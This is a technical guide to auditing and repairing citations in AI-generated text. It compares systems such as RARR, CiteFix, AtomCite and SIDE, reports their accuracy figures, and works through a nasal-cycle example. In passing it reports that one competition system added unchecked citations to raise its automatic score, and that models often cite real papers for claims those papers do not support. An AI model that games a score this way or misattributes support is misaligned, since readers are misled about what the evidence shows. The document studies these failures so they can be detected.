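One way to handle a long source is to show the judge only the most relevant passages. SemanticCite cuts the source into pieces of 512 characters, each overlapping the next by 50. One search picks the 15 pieces closest in meaning to the claim, and another picks 15 that share its words. A model then ranks the combined list and keeps the best three. The judge therefore sees about 1,500 characters, or some 250 words, of a paper that may have 8,000 words, and any caveat that appears only in a lower-ranked piece is left out.

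The other way is to give the model the whole paper and have it find the evidence and decide in one step. RefVerifier now does this by default. Mocan and colleagues describe it as better than their earlier method of ranking passages. It was better on abstracts, but on full papers the best ranking method found the evidence slightly more often (69% against 68%). Whole-paper reading is simpler, though, and a judge has to read everything to establish that a claim is unsupported, because a single passage anywhere in the paper could be enough to support it. An audit could reasonably start with selected passages to save money, then send every claim that fails to a judge with the full text.

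### Rewriting the claim before searching

The rewriting that made such a difference for He and colleagues is called claim normalisation. GPT-5-mini carries it out in three steps:

1. It keeps only the part of the sentence that the citation marker covers and removes the citing author's own additions.
2. It rephrases that part so that it begins with "The study".
3. If several statements remain, it joins them in one sentence with "and", so that each is visible.

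When GPT-5-mini then searched the cited paper using the rewritten claim, it found 64% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, compared with 50% using the original wording. Rewriting the claim helped the search more than the verdict. For 5 of the 18 models tested as judges, the best automatic setup searched with the rewritten claim but judged with the original wording. The whole process cost about 1.2 cents per citation, mostly for reading the cited papers.

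The second step puts the claim into nearly the same form as the AIS test, which suits citations. SemanticCite instead removes the attribution, turning "Smith et al. (2020) found that exercise reduces cardiovascular risk by 30%" into a plain statement about exercise. This loses part of the claim if the sentence is about what Smith found.

The first step is riskier because a rewriter may remove the unsupported part of an AI-written sentence, taking it for the author's own addition. Suppose a sentence reads "The sides switch every two hours, which protects against infection", with one citation at the end. If the rewriter removes the second half, the citation passes, but a reader of the original text will still assume that it covers both halves. An auditor who uses normalisation should therefore keep whatever it removes on the list as a separate claim.

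### Figures, tables and several sources

Most of these systems read text extracted from a PDF. Extraction often scrambles tables and formulas and loses figures, which Haan names as a limit of SemanticCite. AtomCite avoids the problem by showing its judge an image of the cited page. Where only extracted text is available, the auditor needs to check a number from a table against the original page before basing a verdict on it.

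When a claim cites several sources, they may fully support it only in combination. A sentence comparing the nasal cycle in adults and children, for instance, might cite one study of each. SemanticCite judges each source separately, and Haan concedes that it may then label every one "partially supported" even though together they support the whole claim. The AIS definition avoids this problem because *P* can consist of several passages. It makes sense to judge each source alone first, to catch any that don't support the claim at all, and then to judge all the sources cited for the claim together. The log should record which part of the claim each source supports.

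### Why the cited source comes first

Only sources that the writer cited belong in that joint judgment. An auditor who has just searched the web may have found a better source, and could easily conclude that the claim has support and leave the old citation in place. Suppose a search turned up a real trial showing that people with a slow nasal cycle catch fewer colds. Claim 6 would then have support, but not from C, and a reader who looked up C would find nothing about colds.

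*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a test of research reports written by AI systems, uses a checker that gives two verdicts on a claim: whether the original citation supports it, and whether all the available evidence does. The first verdict is based only on the text of the cited source, and any later search for evidence may not change it. The checker is instructed, "Do not let supplementary sources repair the original-citation judgment." It also may not use facts from the model's memory, which would have the same effect as an extra source, or treat failure to obtain a source as a contradiction.

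One case in *CompareDR* is a report on removing alcohol from wine. The report cited a study for its description of a machine called a spinning cone column and for the machine's operating temperatures. The study was about a different process, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under different conditions. A search for spinning cone columns might have confirmed some of the description, but the citation would still have been wrong.

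The case for the rule rests on this reasoning, since Wu and colleagues did not test the rule by itself. They compared their overall scoring with and without the results of source checks, and it matched human preferences between reports in 69 of 80 cases either way. That measure is probably too coarse to show the effect of a few corrected citations. They also found that their checker sometimes marked a report down because it could not open a source, which the instructions forbid. An audit shouldn't rely on instructions alone to enforce its rules. A program can save the first verdict before any further search starts and automatically assign "undecided" when there is no text to read.

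### How accurate the judges were in 2026

On eight real manuscripts with 145 citations, RefVerifier gave the same verdict 71% of the time as a human annotator who had not seen its verdicts. In most of the disagreements, the tool's verdict was "partially supported" and the annotator's was "supported", which happened for 25 of 118 claims. The tool took 11 minutes on a typical manuscript, mostly to find and download the sources.

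Mocan and colleagues also compared judges on 100 biomedical citations, counting partial support as support. Given the passages that people had marked as evidence, the small model GPT-5.4-nano was right in 59% to 65% of cases and the stronger gpt-5.6-terra in 72% to 73%. Having gpt-5.6-terra reason for longer made almost no difference. When gpt-5.6-terra instead received the three passages the tool had found itself, its accuracy fell to between 59% and 64%, about the same as the small model's accuracy with the human-marked passages.

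He and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their best automatic setups, using GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano to classify the citations, reached a macro-F1 of 0.69. When people rewrote the claims and chose the evidence, GPT-5-mini reached 0.75. All of their citations came from library and information science, and the test set had only 144, so results may differ in other fields.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight judges on citations from AI-written research reports. Their scores for combined precision and recall ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 on whether a source was relevant, but only from 0.65 to 0.75 on whether it supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on support, but the margins of error of all eight judges overlapped. The test was deliberately hard, as only 18.4% of its citations supported their claims. Even so, a larger model does not seem to help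 much here, and a judge that reliably recognises a relevant source may still be poor at recognising support.

SemanticCite's figures are harder to use. A version with 4 billion parameters matched the reference label in 66% of 112 test cases, but GPT-4.1 produced those labels and no human checked them, so the result shows how well a small model imitates a large one. SemanticCite also reports 84% on a measure that treats near misses more leniently. That measure ranks "uncertain" below "unsupported", so it penalizes calling a good citation uncertain more than calling it unsupported. An audit should penalize calling it unsupported more.

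Judges do much better when they are given the evidence and it is short. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the model judge only had to compare a claim with the quotations attached to it. Its agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.86 and 0.81, and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.85. Agreement is not this high for every subject or set of labels. In *GANDR* (2026), which deals with legal answers, a model and human annotators chose the same one of four verdicts only 46% of the time.

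These tests suggest that an auditor gains more from obtaining the full text and finding the right passage than from using a more expensive judge model. A person should check every verdict other than "supported" before the text is changed.

### Verdicts for A and C

Three pairs in the nasal-cycle passage have a source to read. For claim 1, the test sentence is "According to A, airflow through the nose alternates between the nostrils". A gives an average time between switches, so any reader would agree with the test sentence, and the verdict is "supported".

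Claim 2 cites the same article for a switch about every 45 minutes, but A gives an average of two hours. The verdict is "contradicted", and the log quotes the two-hour figure. A lenient judge might call this partial support because the sides do switch, but claim 1 already says that, and the point of claim 2 is the interval. He and colleagues would class the mismatch as a misreported figure, which is a major error.

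C would pass a relevance check because it is about the nasal cycle. It also discusses mucus, so a model could easily reason that mucus traps germs and that a slow cycle might therefore mean fewer colds, but that argument isn't in C. Nobody who had read C would agree that "according to C, people with a slow nasal cycle catch fewer colds". The verdict is "unsupported" rather than "contradicted", because nothing in C conflicts with the claim.

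## Finding a source for an uncited claim and placing the citation

In the nasal-cycle passage, claims 3 and 5 have no citation, and claim 4 cites B, which does not exist. The auditor searches the database for passages that support each of these claims, and leaves a claim uncited if it finds none.

### The search, step by step

1. The auditor turns the decontextualised claim into a few search queries.
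2. A search engine returns candidate passages for each query.
3. A reranking model sorts the candidates by relevance, and the auditor keeps the best few.
4. A judge decides whether each remaining passage supports the whole claim, by the same standard as for an existing citation.
5. The auditor chooses among the passages that pass. If none passes after a set number of queries, the search ends and the log lists the queries.

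Step 2 usually combines two kinds of search. Word matching ranks passages higher if they share rare words with the query, such as a surname. Embedding search uses a model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. In *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022) tried both on claims from Wikipedia, searching 134 million web articles. Word matching did better, but each method found sources that the other missed, so the researchers took 100 passages from each.

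A reranker processes the query and the passage together, whereas an embedding model processes them separately. The reranker is slower but more accurate, so it makes sense to use it only on a shortlist. *OPENSCHOLAR* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to answer scientific questions from 45 million open-access papers. The system starts with at least 100 passages per question and keeps five or ten.

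### Why the nearest passage is not evidence

Similarity scores mostly measure whether two texts are about the same thing. "The sides switch every 45 minutes" and "The sides switch every two hours" share a subject and nearly all their words but contradict each other.

In *CiteME*, Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2024) tested whether text similarity alone can identify a missing citation. They collected 130 excerpts from machine-learning papers, each with one citation removed, and used two embedding models to find the Semantic Scholar paper whose title and abstract were most similar to each excerpt. Neither model found the right paper for any excerpt. The test was hard because the fact behind a citation is often in the body of a paper and not in its abstract, but the same is true of many claims in an audit.

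Reranking doesn't solve this, since a passage can be highly relevant without supporting the claim. The judge in step 4 has to decide whether it does. *Camyla* (2026), a system that writes papers on medical image segmentation, includes a simple version of this check. It takes 200 characters of context around each missing citation, searches Semantic Scholar, and has a language model compare the top candidate's title and abstract with the context before inserting the citation. A manual check of 40 manuscripts found that fewer than 5% of the inserted citations were only tangentially related to the claim. That is a good result, but a citation can be on topic and still not support the claim.

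Some systems add citations without checking them. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that writes fact-checking articles. Its last step adds citations for source files that an article mentions but doesn't cite, in order to improve the automatic score. According to the paper, this step "does not verify that a citation is used correctly". If adding unchecked citations can raise a score, that score is a poor measure of whether an audit worked.

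Even a fairly good judge becomes unreliable if it tests many candidates. Suppose it wrongly accepts a share *f* of unsupportive passages, and the auditor tests *n* of them for a claim that has no support in the database. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 5% and ten candidates, this probability is 40%. A second, independent judge with the same error rate would reduce it to about 2.5%, but two language models will often make the same mistake on the same passage, so the actual reduction would be smaller. It is better to test a few strong candidates and have a person confirm each new citation.

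More searching may not help either. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), according to its abstract on OpenTrain, found that fact-check accuracy fell by about 42% on average for two frontier models as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150. Those models were writing whole reports, so the result may not apply to finding a source for one claim.

The auditor also has to be allowed to report that it found no source. Press and colleagues instruct their search system, CiteAgent, to pick a paper after 14 actions. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), which has models reconstruct citations removed from papers, prompts them for a "best guess" when they are uncertain. Both instructions are reasonable in a test where every gap has a right answer, but in an audit they would produce the loosely related references that the audit is supposed to prevent.

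### RARR, the founding method

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, described the first general system for finding sources for text that any language model had already written. The name stands for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. It works as follows:

1. PaLM, a large Google language model, writes questions that cover everything in the text that might need evidence. It does this three times, and the system pools the questions.
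2. Google Search finds web pages for each question.
3. A program moves a window of four sentences across each page, and a relevance model picks the windows that best match the question.
4. In the agreement check, PaLM states the answer that the text implies and the answer that the evidence implies, then decides whether they agree.
5. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the words that need to change and rewrites the text with as few changes as possible. The system rejects edits of more than 50 characters or half the length of the text.
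6. The system chooses a small set of passages that together best cover the questions, and attaches them as a report.

The report is attached to the text as a whole, so readers don't get a citation after each claim. The system also chooses the passages in step 6 by how relevant they are, not by whether they support the claims.

One of the worked examples in the prompt for PaLM is about the nasal cycle and contains the sentence "When you sleep, you switch about every 45 minutes." The evidence is an article that gives about two hours, citing a small 2016 study in *PLOS One*, and the example's answer changes 45 minutes to 2 hours. But the edited sentence is still about sleep, which the article excerpt doesn't mention. The 2016 study is probably the one by Kahana-Zweig and colleagues, whose two-hour average is for people who were awake. A minimal edit can therefore correct a number but leave it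 attached to the wrong condition.

Gao and colleagues measured two things. Attribution is the share of sentences that the evidence fully supports, by the "according to" standard of Rashkin and colleagues:

attribution = (number of fully supported sentences) / (number of sentences).

Preservation measures how much of the original text remains. With *d* for the number of single-character edits, *L* for the original length, and *I* equal to 1 if human raters found the original intent completely preserved and 0 if not,

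preservation = *I* × max(1 − *d*/*L*, 0).

The evaluation measures both attribution and preservation of the original text, because an editor could reach perfect attribution by replacing the text with a copy of any web page and citing that page. The overall score combines the two measures the way an F1 score combines precision and recall.

The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages, on 150 test texts of each kind. "Intent kept" is the share of texts in which the raters found the intent completely preserved.

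| Texts | Attribution before editing | RARR: attribution after / intent kept | EFEC: attribution after / intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | 35.4% | 43.4% / 90.0% | 48.3% / 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% / 92.6% | 51.7% / 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% / 95.6% | 48.7% / 39.7% |

EFEC scored higher on attribution mostly by deleting content. For example, one text named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the years the commission was created and issued its report. EFEC cut this to one sentence giving the year of creation, which was fully supported but lost most of the content. RARR corrected the year of the report from 2016 to 2015 and left the rest unchanged.

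For an audit that isn't allowed to change wording, the most relevant column is attribution before editing. By then the search had already found its evidence, and all the later gains came from changing the text to fit it. Before editing, about two-thirds of the sentences in the factual answers lacked full support from the sources found. Current systems probably do better, since PaLM made many factual errors and search has improved, but an audit still can't find support for a false sentence.

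RARR made some mistakes by treating merely relevant text as evidence. It changed the network that first showed the television series *In the Heat of the Night* from NBC to MeTV, because a page advertised the series on MeTV, which shows repeats. When Gao and colleagues removed the agreement check, the system changed a sentence about starfish arriving on ocean currents to say that they came in ballast water, based on a general article about how invasive species spread. The search worked best for films, people and events, and poorly for statements so obvious that few pages include them, such as "Video games require electricity".

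### Queries that can find contradicting sources

A simpler system could skip the questions and use each sentence as the search query. Gao and colleagues tried this on the factual answers and got an overall score of 67.8, compared with 68.1 for questions, with attribution scored automatically. When they excluded Wikipedia from the search results, the scores fell to 60.3 for sentence queries and 64.3 for questions. Sentence queries evidently work well when somebody has already published a similar sentence.

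They also tend to confirm whatever the sentence claims. One text stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. Searching for that sentence brought up an article that supported it. The question "Which state produces the most peaches?" brought up a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. The question was the better query, but it got a lower score because RARR then had to edit the text. A team that tunes its search to add as many citations as possible would likewise end up with queries that confirm errors.

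To avoid this, the auditor should leave the detail in doubt out of at least one query. For claim 2 of the nasal-cycle passage, the auditor would ask how often the sides switch, without mentioning 45 minutes. An open question may be too vague to find anything in a large database, so a second query can include the detail. The judge should label each candidate as supporting, contradicting or neither, and the log should keep the contradicting ones even when another source supports the claim. RARR instead counts a sentence as attributed if any source supports it, though Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some uses need a stricter rule that also requires that no source contradict the sentence.

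Cited papers sometimes contradict the claims they are attached to. *MagTrace* (2026) tested a system that reports the magnetic order of materials and cites papers for it. When the model answered from memory, the cited paper's abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of the 122 citations that had an abstract to check (17%). The rate fell to 5% with a single search and 7% with a full search agent.

### OpenScholar and Anthropic's citation agent

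OpenScholar adds citations as its final step. The language model drafts an answer from the retrieved passages, writes up to three comments criticising the draft, and revises it, running further searches if a comment requires them. The same model then checks that the retrieved passages adequately support every statement that needs a citation, and inserts any missing citations. It does not delete sentences at this stage, so unsupported claims stay in the answer.

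Asai and colleagues report that GPT-4o's combined score for citation precision and recall on computer-science questions was 31 out of 100 when it was simply given retrieved passages, and 40 with the complete system. That gain comes from the whole process, including better retrieval and the revisions. The final step has a weakness as an audit, because the model checks its own work against passages it has already used.

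In Anthropic's Research feature, one agent plans the work and writes the report, several others search, and a separate citation agent works on the finished text. The lead agent has instructions not to include citations, according to jc-aiwiki's *anthropic cookbook research agent prompts*. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* explains that the citation agent then receives the documents and the report and looks for where citations belong.

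Anthropic has published the citation agent's prompt. *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (ArthurChiao, 2025), which translates the company's post into Chinese, also reprints the prompt in full. The agent may add citations only where a source directly supports the text, and must "keep all content 100% identical", including the spaces. It should cite key facts that readers would want to verify, but not common knowledge. Each citation should cover a complete thought and preferably come at the end of a sentence, and the agent should not cite the same source twice in one sentence.

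The system also enforces the rule about wording by stripping the citations from the agent's output and rejecting the output if the remaining text differs from the original report. Any audit should include this check, which is easy to add. It can't detect a citation to the wrong source, though. Anthropic's post lists citation accuracy among the qualities a model judge scored, but gives no figure for it.

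### How often a search finds the right paper

CiteME was the first demanding test of this step. Models that answered from memory found the cited paper for 4.2% to 18.5% of excerpts, depending on the model and prompt. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because Press and colleagues had removed every excerpt it could answer from memory. CiteAgent, which let GPT-4o search Semantic Scholar and read papers, found 35.3%. Human experts found 69.7%, with at most two minutes for each excerpt.

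In half of the 50 failures that Press and colleagues examined, CiteAgent misinterpreted the excerpt. One excerpt described how Reed and colleagues generated images from text "by training a conditional GAN", with the missing citation right after those words. The citation was for the conditional GAN, a type of image-generating model, but CiteAgent searched for Reed's work on text and images.

*CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added two main tools, one that fetches the text around the excerpt and one that searches inside papers instead of only their titles and abstracts. Accuracy rose from 35.4% to 45.1% with GPT-4o, and reached 68.1% with DeepSeek-R1, close to the human figure. With Kimi-K2, CiteGuard found 59.7% of the papers on CiteME, 55.0% on excerpts from physics and mathematics, and only 28.3% on biomedical excerpts, though the last two sets had just 20 excerpts each.

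A search can succeed without finding the original paper. Choi and colleagues asked experts whether CiteGuard's suggestions provided evidence at least as strong as the original reference. With Kimi-K2, the first suggestion met that standard 71.6% of the time, and at least one of five did 87.8% of the time. CiteGuard sometimes declines to suggest a paper when the remaining results are irrelevant, which makes it a better example for an audit to follow than CiteAgent.

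In the same paper, GPT-4o had to decide whether a paper was the right citation for an excerpt. It accepted only 16% to 17% of the correct papers from their abstracts, and 36% to 38% from their full text. A judge this strict would leave many supportable claims uncited.

*ReCite* (2026) reports a newer test in which systems insert citations into text from papers published in 2024 and 2025. Its own system did best, scoring 39% on combined precision and recall when only the original author's choice counted as correct, and 55% when other supportive papers counted too. General-purpose agents such as Claude Code did considerably worse.

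An audit is easier than these tests because any source that supports the claim will do. But it is also harder, because a language model may have written a claim that no source supports. The tests use sentences from human-written papers whose authors had a source, so they don't measure how often a system wrongly finds a source for an unsupported claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) gives some idea of the risk. Two models that almost never invented references, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6, still cited real papers for claims the papers did not support in 13.1% and 20.2% of cases, according to a model judge that read titles and abstracts.

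A failed search is also weak evidence that no source exists. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested whether deep-research agents could find a known set of older primary papers. GPT-5.5 found 38.9% of them and Edison, a specialised literature-search agent, found 29.5%, although the instructions limited each run to 20 papers.

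### SIDE and Wikipedia's weak citations

Petroni and colleagues' system, SIDE, looks for better sources for claims that already have a citation. It writes a query from the claim, the sentences before it, and the titles of the section and article. It scores each candidate passage and the existing citation by how well they support the claim. If a candidate scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

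The developers trained SIDE on millions of existing Wikipedia citations, assuming that most of them are good. SIDE ranked the existing source first for about half of the citations in featured articles, which Wikipedia's editors select for quality. Because Wikipedia records evidence that supports its claims and not evidence that contradicts them, SIDE never learned to look for contradicting evidence, which Petroni and colleagues name as an open problem.

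They then asked crowd workers to compare SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations, without telling them which was which. Among the tenth of citations that SIDE rated least likely to support their claims, the workers preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. But the workers often disagreed with one another, and they saw only one passage from each source. The researchers rechecked 136 existing citations for which the workers had found no evidence, and found that about 30% of the sources did contain full evidence, sometimes spread over several passages.

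Wikipedia users were harder to satisfy. Scientific American's *A More Reliable Wikipedia Could Come from AI Research Assistants* reports that, in the version published in 2023, 21% preferred SIDE's citation and 10% the existing one. It describes another 39% as having no preference. Aleksandra Urman, a computational communication scientist at the University of Zurich, points out that users were about twice as likely to want neither citation as to want SIDE's, in which case they would still have had to search for a source themselves. SIDE had picked out these citations as weak, so good replacements were bound to be difficult to find. The result supports using such a system to suggest sources to an editor, but not to replace citations unsupervised.

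### Choosing among sources that pass

When several sources support the same claim, the best choice is usually the one that covers every qualifier in the claim and is closest to where the fact was established, such as the study itself rather than an article that mentions it. If two are equally good, the auditor should prefer the one that readers can open.

Many search tools favour famous papers instead. OpenScholar uses citation counts to pick the top ten papers for each keyword on Semantic Scholar, and again when it reranks passages. *ReadingMachine* (2026), a system that summarises large collections of documents, allows at most four citations per claim and gives priority to the most prominent. This is partly reasonable, because citation counts filter out a lot of poor work and readers expect the founding paper when a text mentions a well-known method.

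A citation count measures how much attention a paper has received overall, not whether it supports a particular claim. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and if many tools choose sources by citation count, papers that are already highly cited will gain even more. It seems best to use the count only to break ties, after the judge has checked whether each paper supports the claim.

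On the open web, the bias can favour commercial pages. According to ArthurChiao's translation, Anthropic's testers noticed that the company's early research agents chose pages optimised for search engines over lower-ranked academic papers and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the prompts helped. Date filters can also exclude good sources. Camyla searches only for papers from 2000 onwards, so it could not have cited Kayser's own work from 1895.

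### Where the citation goes

A citation should go directly after the clause it supports. If it comes at the end of a paragraph, the reader can't tell whether it covers the whole paragraph or only the last sentence. CiteAgent's mistake with the conditional GAN shows how much information a citation's position carries.

When a sentence draws on several sources, each citation belongs right after the part it supports: "Kayser described the cycle in 1895 [D], and it continues during sleep [E]." Putting both at the end would suggest that each source supports the whole sentence. Two citations should appear together only if both sources support the same words, or if the claim needs both.

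If one source supports an entire sentence, a single citation at the end is enough, and repeating it after every clause makes the sentence harder to read. Anthropic's prompt forbids such repetition. An audit should allow an exception when a clause from another source comes in between, because a single citation at the end would then credit part of the sentence to the wrong source. The source should be cited again in a new sentence if readers might otherwise credit the claim to a different source.

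More citations are not always better. ReadingMachine's drafts lost about a third of their citations, so a repair step inserted each missing source at least once, and some claims ended up with as many as 14 citations. That step had to place every source on a list, but an audit starts from the claim, so it can stop at one good source, or two independent ones if the claim is likely to be disputed.

The language model should choose the source and the position, and ordinary code should do the rest. *GRASP* (2026) describes a system for writing related-work sections that separates these tasks. Where a paper uses numbered citations, the model outputs only a number, and a program converts it into the author and year. The full reference should come from a database record. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), three models with web search got every field right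 in 50.9% of the references they wrote, and field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. A tool that retrieves the records directly raised the share of fully correct references to 78.3%.

### Sources for claims 3, 4 and 5

For claim 3, the auditor first searches "Who first described the nasal cycle, and when?", which could bring up a different name or date. A second query adds "Kayser 1895". The supporting sentence is in the introduction of D, a paper about simulated airflow, so a search limited to titles and abstracts would probably miss it. D gives only the surname, but the date and the discovery leave little doubt about who is meant, so the auditor accepts D and notes in the log that "Richard" does not appear in it. Kayser's original publication would be a better source, but it isn't in the database.

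The query for claim 4 is "What happens to the nasal cycle during sleep?" It could just as easily have returned a source reporting that the cycle stops. It returns E, which states that the cycle is present during sleep, so E can replace B.

For claim 5, the auditor asks whether people notice their nasal cycle and finds A, which the passage already cites. According to A, the cycle usually goes unnoticed. "Most people never notice it" is slightly stronger, but an ordinary reader would accept it as a report of what A says, and the log quotes A's wording in case the author wants to soften "never". The sentence needs its own citation to A, because the two sentences before it now cite other sources:

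> (3) Richard Kayser described the cycle in 1895 [D]. (4) It continues during sleep [E]. (5) Most people never notice it [A].

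## Deciding what to keep, move, remove or leave uncited

The auditor has a verdict on every citation and new sources for some claims, and must now decide what to change. A table of rules written beforehand is better than having a language model decide each case afresh, because the same verdict then always leads to the same action, and a reviewer who spots a bad change can trace it to the verdict behind it.

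### From verdict to action

| What the auditor found | If a search finds a supporting source | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Keep (no search needed) | Keep |
| Partly supported | Repoint to a source for the whole claim, or add one for the missing part | Keep, and log the missing part |
| Unsupported | Repoint | Remove |
| Fabricated | Repoint | Remove |
| Contradicted | Log the conflict, and let a person decide whether to repoint | Remove, and report the claim as contradicted |
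| Undecided | Keep and flag | Keep and flag |
| No citation | Add | Leave uncited |

The auditor fixes correctable errors in a reference, such as a wrong year, before judging the source.

When a source only partly supports a claim, it helps to know how the claim goes beyond it. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* has to decide whether a claim overstates a point in the source or adds one the source doesn't mention. An added point may have its own source, which the auditor can look for, but an overstated point usually needs rewording, which is up to the author.

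The table puts repointing before removal because a wrong citation is often a valid source attached to the wrong claim. Even a garbled reference may contain a surname or subject that leads to the right work, and removing it first would discard that clue.

Removal comes before rewriting because it leaves the author's statement as it was.

An undecided verdict never leads to deletion, since a paywall or a badly scanned page isn't evidence for or against the claim. A close call between two verdicts needs the same caution and should go to a person, because defaulting to the harsher one can remove a good citation. *Verifiable by Construction* tells its judge to pick the harsher verdict when it can't choose, which is sensible for a test but not for an audit.

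### CiteFix: moving citations without removing any

In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) describe a repair step they developed at Amazon for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Many facts in its answers did not appear in the documents cited for them. For one model, Model C, about 80% of these facts did appear in another document the system had retrieved. Across the four models they audited, this share ranged from 67% to 91%. This is the best evidence for first trying to move a citation to another document, at least when the auditor has the writer's documents.

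CiteFix splits an answer at its citation markers, so that each piece ends with one or more citations. It then scores every retrieved document against each piece. If a piece had two citations, the two highest-scoring documents become its new citations.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared several ways of computing the score. The table gives their results for Model C. Changes in correctly cited facts are measured against the uncorrected answers, and nine out of ten facts took no longer than the time shown.

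| Method | What the score measures | Correctly cited facts | Time per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Words that the fact and the document share | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Keywords and context | Shared words, plus the document's relevance to the user's question | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
| BERTScore | Similarity in meaning, word by word | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
| Fine-tuned BERTScore | The same, after training on examples of good and bad citations | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
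| Language model | The model's own choice of document | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

The second method combines a keyword score *k* with a relevance score *r*:

score = 0.8*k* + 0.2*r*.

For each word of the fact, BERTScore finds the most similar word in the document, then averages those similarities. A sixth method, which uses the writing model's attention patterns, was tested only in a toy experiment.

Simple word matching did nearly as well as the trained model and far better than asking a language model. It worked well because the writer had usually taken the fact from one of a few documents and kept some of its wording. It would do worse in a large database, where many documents share those words.

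The evaluation covered 50 questions, and two people needed two and a half days to check each configuration. They counted an answer as accurate only if it scored at least 0.8 on five measures of relevance, correctness and completeness and had at most one invented fact. The two best methods raised the number of accurate answers by 15.5% and 15.8%. Most of the published percentages are close to multiples of 1/38, so Model C probably started with 38 accurate answers and gained about six. That is a useful gain for so little work, but the sample is small.

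The same step can also do harm. Model B already cited well, but the keyword-and-context method cut its lead over uncorrected Model C from 21% to 10.5%, or about four questions. CiteFix replaces a citation whenever another document scores higher, even if the original was right. An auditor avoids this by checking the existing citation first and keeping it if it passes.

A more basic limit of CiteFix is that it keeps the number of citations fixed. Some document always has the highest score, so even an invented fact keeps a citation, now to the document that matches it best. After correction, about two-thirds of Model C's remaining unverifiable facts were invented, up from a fifth. In the nasal-cycle passage, claim 6 would still cite an article on the nasal cycle, although none of those articles mentions colds.

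### AtomCite: judging the page, then choosing an action

AtomCite, which Qian and colleagues published in September 2026, can both move and remove citations. It handles answers about a single document, such as a contract or a medical file, in which each citation is a page number. It works in five stages:

1. Ordinary code extracts the claims and pairs each one with the pages it cites.
2. The system fetches the cited page, both as an image and as extracted text, along with up to two pages on either side.
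3. One check reads the text of the cited page and another examines its image. If the claim fails, the system looks for support on the neighbouring pages.
4. Fixed rules combine the results into a verdict.
5. A fixed policy turns the verdict into an action.

If the cited page supports the claim, the system keeps the citation. If only a neighbouring page does, it changes the page number. If neither does, it deletes the claim and its citation. If the two checks directly contradict each other, or the system can't reach a verdict, it keeps the claim and citation but flags them. Qian and colleagues summarise the principle as "uncertainty must never silently delete content or grant it false authority".

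AtomCite's code requires the verdict to be based only on the cited page. It can use support found on a neighbouring page only to suggest a repair.

The image check saves many good citations. For example, the text-only version rejected a claim about the fat content of safflower because the extracted text had lost the columns of the table that supported it on the cited page. With good text extraction but no images, AtomCite recognised 70% to 74% of the correct citations, compared with 90% to 91% with images. Good sentences could be deleted if their citations are among those it misses.

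How the two checks are combined matters just as much. When they disagree mildly, AtomCite follows the image. Qian and colleagues also tried always accepting the more negative result, and the share of correct citations that the system recognised fell from 90.4% to 65.0%. An auditor who adds a second judge and lets either one veto a citation should also expect to reject more correct citations.

### What the repairs achieved

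To test the repairs, Qian and colleagues built a set of 928 citations with known answers. Of these, 318 were correct, so precision before any repair was 34.3%. Another 362 had the wrong page number, and the rest accompanied claims that the document supported only partly or not at all. They ran AtomCite with models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and compared it with their own reimplementation of CiteFix and an adapted version of RARR, which edits text to fit evidence.

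| System | Precision after repair | Correct claims kept | Errors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite | 87–90% | 92% | 94–95% |
| CiteFix (reimplemented) | 50.3% | 100% | 54.9% |
| RARR (adapted) | 36.8% | 94% | 15.7% |

CiteFix's perfect retention means little, since it can't remove anything. It was the best at repointing. When the right page was within reach, it found that exact page 80.5% of the time, against 68% to 73% for AtomCite. It fell behind because it had no way to handle invented claims. RARR can edit a sentence but can't change a page number, so it was bound to do badly on a test where wrong page numbers were the most common error. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CiteFix, because Qian and colleagues reported results for the language-model version and could not train the BERTScore version without Amazon's private data.

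The 92% retention rate covers only the 318 true claims that had correct citations to begin with, and about 26 of those were lost. Another 362 true claims had wrong page numbers, and for 111 of them the right page was more than two pages away. AtomCite can't repair those citations, so its policy is to delete the claims. If it deleted all 111, it removed about a fifth of the true claims in the test (137 of 680).

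Removing only the citations would have raised precision by the same amount, because a removed citation drops out of the count whether or not its sentence stays. Deleting the sentences also removes false claims. This suits AtomCite better than most audits because its answers are supposed to come from one document, so a claim with no support in that document probably shouldn't be there. In a literature review, a claim may have its source in a paper that the database lacks.

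Searching more widely for a replacement did not help. In a variant of the system, Qian and colleagues widened the search from one page on either side to five. It then found 39% of the correct pages within range, down from 69%, partly because they capped the number of pages it could read, but also because the wider search included more plausible wrong pages. On errors that models had made naturally, only 51% to 59% of the new page numbers were on the list of correct pages. The true figure is probably higher because that list was incomplete.

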